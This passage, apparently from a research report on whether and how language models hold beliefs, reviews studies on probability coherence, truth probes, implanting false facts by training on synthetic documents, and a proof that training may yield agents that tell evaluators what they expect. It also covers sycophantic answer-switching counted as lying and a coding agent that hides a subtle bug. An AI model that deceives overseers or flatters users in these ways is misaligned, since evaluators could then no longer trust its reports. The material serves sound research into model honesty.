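Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke these laws, and in much the same systematic ways as people. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to questions on thirty groups of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they usually found violations in more than half of the groups. When they asked the related questions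 in one conversation, the figure fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

These results don't conflict with the success of the hidden number. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.6 in one conversation and dry weather 0.5 in another breaks the laws of probability, but an observer can still predict that it will recommend an umbrella to anyone who hates getting wet. Smolin and Wilder allow for random variation around each belief, so small inconsistencies reduce their accuracy only slightly. Yamin and colleagues also found that the models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities were not always the most coherent. An observer who wants to predict a model's decisions depends more on the model acting on its beliefs than on those beliefs obeying the laws of probability.

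Models also differ in how they respond to evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable models update their degrees of belief more consistently with probability theory, even before any training as chatbots. Filbry and colleagues tested how models update using invented proteins, giving them every probability they needed to identify a protein from experimental results. The models' answers were far from correct without reasoning, but the newer models were nearly exact with it in the simpler version of the task. When the calculation was too hard to do by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro could approximate it by writing a program.

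A model can do a task well without following Bayes' rule. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models made nearly Bayesian updates when given evidence in some ways, but used what looked like a learned rule of thumb when given it in others. The rule of thumb often did better on the task, apparently because the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, and exact calculation from wrong assumptions gives wrong answers. In those cases, an observer who expected perfect Bayesian updating would predict the model's behaviour less accurately, even though the model was performing well.

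### Beliefs that change during reasoning

A model's degree of belief may also depend on the reasoning it happens to produce. Smolin and Wilder asked two models to reason about each case five times without giving a number, then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, a model might give a higher probability after it began by noting the patient's age than after it began with his normal weight.

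They also tested whether answers given after one piece of reasoning could predict answers given after another. These predictions were usually better than chance, but predictions from answers that followed the same reasoning were generally more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. This supports treating separate conversations as separate believers with many beliefs in common. It also means an observer who has read the reasoning can predict the next decision better than one who knows only which model is running.

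A model's choice of action may be settled well before it finishes reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model in the maze at many points and made it choose a direction at once. In a typical decision, the direction it chose stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a choice in its reasoning, the direction had almost always stopped changing before then, typically about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. In those cases, an observer who could interrupt the model could predict its move sooner than one who waited for the stated choice.

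### What people expect of language models

Most users see a language model do a few things and guess what else it can do, as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. The study collected almost 19,000 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic.

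For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change people's estimates of whether it could answer the other. The changes people made were fairly regular, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict when they would happen. It predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones. For instance, people would doubt that a model could answer a hard question if it had failed an easy one, but they would learn little from seeing it pass the easy one.

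These expectations are sensible for people but can fail for language models. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about saving and spending but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly answered a question about players swapping positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

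Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can be worse to use when people wrongly infer what it can do from what they have seen it do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. The second model is at least as good at every task. But a user who sees it solve an advanced calculus problem will probably trust it with elementary ones too, and so may get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic problems.

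To see how often this happens, they scored how well people's estimated expectations fitted eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst, 0.47. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for a cautious user, the order reversed and GPT-4 came last, but by a small margin (0.379 against 0.392). A clearer finding was that people trusted all eight models too much on questions the models got wrong, giving them on average about a 60 per cent chance of being right.

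These models are now old, and each person saw only one answer, so regular users of current systems may do better. But the same kind of mistake has appeared in later work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for anyone who understood it. For example, a model may define metaphor correctly but fail to recognise one. The paper warns researchers who use models in place of human subjects that a model that closely matches people on one task won't necessarily match them on related ones.

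A model's own explanations might help people predict it. Researchers call an explanation *simulatable* to the extent that it lets someone predict the model's other outputs. But when someone changes a question slightly, the model's new answer doesn't always fit the explanation it gave before. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a 2025 study found that explanations helped people more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge. Since experiments with people are slow, researchers now often have another language model make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that this second model can predict correctly without using the explanation, so its success may be little evidence of whether the explanation would help a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a better comparison,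 in which both people and models predict a system's answers before and after they see its explanations.

The people in these studies had a harder task than the observer in the kidney experiment. That observer used some answers about a patient to predict other answers about the same patient, and had already seen how the model behaved in hundreds of similar cases. The people had to infer what else a model was likely to know from one thing it knew. This requires assumptions about which abilities and beliefs go together, as well as the assumption that a confident model acts confidently. The assumptions about what goes together that people have learned from dealing with each other may not hold for a language model.

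## Whether looking inside a model removes the need for a theory of mind

If assumptions learned from people can mislead an observer of language models, one alternative to inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour is to look for them inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend this. They point out that a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money, so offering it bets is a doubtful way to learn what it believes. But unlike anyone studying a person, researchers with a copy of a model can see every number it computes, run it again from exactly the same state, and change one number to see what happens.

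One can state the hope as an argument:

1. A belief is a representation inside the believer.
2. Researchers can read a model's inner states directly.
3. They can therefore find out what a model believes without assuming anything about how beliefs lead to behaviour.

Dispositionalists reject the first premise, but even if that premise is true, the conclusion is doubtful. Most representationalists also require the believer to be ready to use the representation, which is why they deny that Andi believes the sentence about giraffes stored in her head. To know whether a model uses a representation as a belief, an observer needs some idea of what beliefs do. The second premise is true of the numbers, but they aren't labelled with what they represent.

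### How a probe works

The usual way to label them is with a probe, a small separate program that researchers train on a model's inner activity. To build a probe for truth, they go through five steps:

1. They collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia".
2. They feed each sentence to the model, which processes it in a series of stages called layers. At every layer, the model has a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 32 layers, each list contains 4,096 numbers.
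3. They choose a layer and copy the list for the final full stop, because information from the whole sentence can reach that point.
4. They find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted total is high for true sentences and low for false ones.
5. They test the probe on new sentences. It receives only the numbers, never the words.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula for the fourth step:

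> Pr(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here *h* is the list of numbers for a sentence, μ is the average list, and *w* contains the weights. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any total into a probability. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. If a sentence's numbers differed from the average by 2 and −1, its total would be 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5, and the probe would give it a 92 per cent probability of being true. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because the probe gives a sentence a higher probability of being true the further its numbers lie in the direction of *w*.

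The labels in the first step record which sentences are true, but the researchers want to know what the model believes, so the method works only if the model believes most of the true sentences and few of the false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this assumption with Davidson's and Lewis's principle of charity. It depends on a view of how beliefs arise, namely that a model trained on much of the internet should have learned where Paris is. No one can supply agreed labels for questions such as whether people have free will.

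Even with good labels, the probe may be detecting something other than truth. Nearly all the sentences researchers can use are ones that most Westerners believe and that anyone can check online. A probe that detected either property would do just as well on them.

### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

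| Condition | What it requires | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | it is mostly right about things the model should know | it marks "Paris is in Australia" as true |
| **Coherence** | it gives consistent results for negated, combined and reworded sentences | it marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| **Uniformity** | the same way of reading it works for different subjects | it works for cities but is reversed for sums |
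| **Use** | the model uses it as a belief in working out what to write | changing it makes no difference to what the model writes |

Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, that a model represent truth in the same way across domains, is partly for the observer's benefit. They accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no simple probe could read. Such a model would have beliefs in a sense, but there would be no single representation of truth for researchers to find.

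The best-known early probes met the first condition but not the second. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later found truth directions that worked across topics and sentence structures, which suggested that models might have a general representation of truth.

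Poulis and colleagues explained part of the disagreement by probing every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on simple sentences about cities classified such sentences almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as less likely to be true than a false negated sentence. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same sentences classified both kinds well. The early probes had probably picked up some feature of the wording. For sums, and for counting how many cities on a list are in Germany, a truth direction appeared only in later layers and was less reliable.

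*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation, but *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both findings can hold, because a model can have general and specialised truth directions at once. They trained separate probes in Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four subjects, but none was much better than guessing at detecting when the model told users what they wanted to hear. A single probe trained on all the kinds of example worked on all of them.

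The failure with flattery is hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred another answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. It may have been one, but the expert may also have persuaded the model, as a mathematician might persuade a student to change her answer. In that case, the probes trained on facts were right not to detect a lie. The probe trained on all the examples doesn't settle this, because those answers were already labelled as lies in its training data. To decide whether the model lied, an observer needs to know how much it trusts experts and how much it tries to please them.

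### Why use depends on goals

Ying and colleagues also shifted the model's activity along different truth directions while it answered questions. Shifting it along a specialised direction increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but shifting it along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The general direction therefore seems to meet the conditions of accuracy and uniformity but not the condition of use.

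This conclusion is tentative, because testing whether a model uses a representation requires the observer to know how the model's output ought to change. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a user who wants to save money and asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the $50 player because it is cheaper. Researchers then alter the model's activity so that its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" moves towards false, and the model recommends the $75 player, saying that this one is cheaper. This would be good evidence that the model uses the representation as a belief.

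The model's switch from the $50 player to the $75 one is good evidence that the altered state was a belief that the $50 player is cheaper only if the model is trying to save the user money. A model that had the same belief but wanted her to overspend would start by recommending the $75 player and switch to the $50 one. If the observer ignores the model's stated reasons and considers only its recommendations, the model could also have wanted her to overspend and recommended the $50 player because it believed the $75 one was cheaper. Reversing that belief would also make it switch to the $75 player. The intervention therefore shows that the inner state affects the recommendation, but not which belief the state is. The first explanation is more plausible because a capable model should know which number is bigger, but this reasoning again relies on charity, the assumption that the model's beliefs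 are mostly true.

It is much easier to test whether a model uses a representation when researchers know what the model is doing. If they change its representation of "People" from plural to singular, it should predict "is" instead of "are". In another case, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, found an internal pattern that recorded which tiles were where, and changed a tile in that pattern from black to white. The network's next moves suited the altered board. The researchers could tell because they knew the rules and knew that the network's task was to predict moves. For belief in general, Herrmann and Levinstein say that the "master algorithm" by which a language model turns what it represents into text is still opaque. In this report's terms, that algorithm includes the model's decision rule, so researchers who look for beliefs inside the model still need to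 know that rule.

### Belief and acceptance

A state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. Suppose a woman is planning an outdoor wedding. She thinks it will probably stay dry, but a soaked reception would be a disaster, so she hires a tent, warns the caterers and works out where the guests will leave their umbrellas. Philosophers say that she doesn't believe it will rain but *accepts* that it will, meaning that she treats it as settled when she acts. She takes no precautions for a picnic the next day, though the forecast is the same.

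In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current probes can't tell belief from acceptance. Like beliefs, the things a model accepts may affect its output, fit together fairly well and concern many subjects. The booking agent might plan around a missed connection when its user has a job interview, but ignore the same risk when she is going on holiday. A probe that detected "the connection will be missed" during the first booking would not show whether the agent believed it or only accepted it. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, while acceptance varies with the stakes.

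Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by studying a model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation, varying what users ask for, what tools the model has and what it has already read. They compare this with research on electric fish, where biologists found a filtering mechanism only after watching the fish catch prey, which showed them what kind of electrical signal to test.

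Probes can still be useful despite this argument. If a probe read "probably dry" for both the wedding and the picnic but the plans differed, that would be evidence of one stable belief and two different policies about risk. But the researchers would first have to know that beliefs shouldn't vary with the stakes, and then choose situations with different stakes and the same evidence.

### Implanting a false fact

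Researchers can also give a model a belief and see whether their tests find it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, they had another model write 40,000 documents in which the false fact was true, including news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them along with ordinary web pages. For comparison, they told the model the fact in its instructions, or used a technique that edits particular associations inside the model.

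They then measured what they called the depth of the belief. Most of their tests come from the everyday idea of belief.

| Test | Everyday assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| **The model writes software for a smart oven** | people act on a belief even when nobody mentions it |
| **It estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment** | people draw conclusions from what they believe |
| **Researchers say it was trained on something false and ask what it really believes** | someone who is only playing along can stop |
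| **Another model argues with it over four turns** | people defend what they believe |
| **A probe checks whether the fact resembles known truths inside the model** | none, since people attribute beliefs without knowing what they look like inside |

Models trained on the documents usually passed, while the editing technique worked badly throughout. The trained models used the false fact in their work and kept to it under pressure, except when it contradicted something very basic. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Like Geraldine, it had some of the dispositions of a believer and lacked others.

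The models that had only read the fact in their instructions illustrate Friedman and Duede's worry. They used the fact in their work and often abandoned it when challenged, as one would expect of acceptance. Yet an ordinary truth probe classified most of these facts as true, just as it did for the models trained on documents, so someone who relied on that probe alone would have missed the difference.

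Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model. They implanted twenty false facts and twenty true ones, then looked for any direction that separated the false facts from true statements, even on a subject left out of the probe's training. The probe detected most of the false facts, but none about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about earlier events. They point out that a detectable difference doesn't imply disbelief. For instance, the documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that. A person's memory of reading about a fire may also differ in many ways from a memory of seeing one, though both can be beliefs.

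The argument test has a different problem. Beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence, so a model that keeps a false belief after hearing good objections may be stubborn rather than deeply convinced. The fairest comparison is with how firmly the model defends things it learned in the usual way.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a special part of its instructions. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from, since people don't usually cite their instructions for what they know. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the model's success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The belief held up less well under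 pressure than one implanted with its own set of documents.

Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning its instructions raised the success rate on some tests. It also made the result harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to hide the signs of acceptance. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a model into words that the activity makes more likely. When the original model dealt with a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent. In the trained models, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

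This is useful evidence against simple pretence. But it depends on the assumption that a model repeating something it disbelieves will represent it as false at that moment, as a nervous liar might. A novelist can write a whole chapter without once thinking that it is made up. Sutradhar and Roger are careful to say that they call something a belief when the model behaves as if it believes it.

### The representationalist reply

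A representationalist can accept all of this and keep the first premise. Doctors learned to recognise diabetes by its symptoms before anyone could measure blood sugar, but the disease isn't the symptoms. Similarly, researchers may need folk psychology to find a model's beliefs even if those beliefs are inner states. Goldstein and Levinstein's case for representations in language models suggests they could be. Once researchers have found them, inner evidence might settle disputes that behaviour can't. If the man who bet on rain were a machine, Nina and Tom could look for one state that changed when he read a forecast and another that changed when he needed a taxi.

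That would be an advance, but they would still be using a theory to decide which state was the belief. They would be assuming that forecasts change beliefs about the weather and that needing a taxi changes what money is worth to someone. Lewis included causes of this kind in the role that defines a belief. Looking inside the model lets an observer check more of that role than observing behaviour alone.

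*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) sets out a research programme on these lines, with the long-term aim of producing a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and supposes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen will win, and then the goal of moving the queen. Chalmers would start from a system's computations and, where necessary, its surroundings, whereas Lewis's interpreter started from all the physical facts about Karl.

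Chalmers's programme exposes the gap in the original argument because it requires a log to record attitudes as well as contents. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one, and a probe that detects only "earthquake" can't distinguish these. Chalmers thinks that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. He also thinks that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it wants, and that this principle is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. He expects AI systems to follow some version of it, though they may differ greatly from people in other ways. His programme therefore still uses a small theory of mind and leaves the rest of the theory open.

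Chalmers also describes an experiment that shows why finding the right place in a model is not enough to identify a belief. Researchers located activity in a model called GPT-J that was important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered the model so that it produced "Rome". The altered model then generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower, as if it had a new belief. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Whether the researchers changed a belief or only an association depends on how many of the usual consequences of a belief something must have to count as one.

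Chalmers thinks that a neural network would encode active judgements in its current activity and standing beliefs in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. But some beliefs may have no representation of their own. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris arguably also believes that it is in Paris or Madrid, that it is in Paris or Lima, and so on. No system can store an endless series of beliefs separately, and no log of its beliefs could list them all. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important beliefs, or letting researchers search for the ones they want.

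These are sensible ways to keep the log short, but they don't settle which unstored beliefs the system has. It is similarly unclear whether a person who could add 245 and 382, but hasn't yet, believes that the sum is 627. To decide which unstored beliefs to attribute, an observer has to know which conclusions the system reaches readily, and that is a fact about its dispositions to reason. A representationalist can say that these beliefs are derived from stored ones, but must then explain how the system derives them.

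### Honest answers and approved answers

Training a model to say what it believes would be simpler. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The most useful answers would be about things that people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee that a model will say what it believes.

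They represent an agent's beliefs as a model of what causes what in its environment. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if no other answer is more probable on the agent's own model, given what it has observed:

> answer *y* is honest if and only if Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible answer *y′*

A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman may honestly make a wrong call. But Friedl and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Developers might therefore hope to produce an honest agent by rewarding true answers.

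Developers can reward only answers that they *think* are true. Suppose an engineer trains an agent to say whether pieces of code work. During training she makes no mistakes, but some later code contains a bug too subtle for her to notice.

| Code | Honest agent | Agent that predicts the engineer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Training: works** | "works" | "works" |
| **Training: obvious bug** | "faulty" | "faulty" |
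| **Later: subtle bug** | "faulty" | "works" |

Both agents get full marks in training. The proof generalises this example. If an evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, then rewarding truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in that situation. An agent that predicts the evaluator perfectly will therefore also get full marks in training, and the training method may produce this agent if it doesn't favour some perfect performers over others. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that performs perfectly is dishonest, because agreeing with the mistakes earns more reward.

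The first theorem depends heavily on the condition that the training method favours neither honest nor dishonest agents. It shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that it is likely, and a real training method might happen to favour honest agents. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that questions are unambiguous, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. The first two assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice, so relaxing them would probably not help developers.

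The two agents in the table have different goals but can have the same beliefs about the code. Even an observer who could read their beliefs perfectly would need to know their goals to predict which one would report the subtle bug.

The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out training methods that use a model's inner states. Developers could reward an agent when its answers match what a probe reads inside it. But they would have trained the probe on sentences that people can check, and those sentences have the same labels whether the label means "true" or "what people would judge to be true". A probe that had learned to detect what people would judge to be true would pass every test the developers could give it, and would label the wrong answer about the subtle bug as true.
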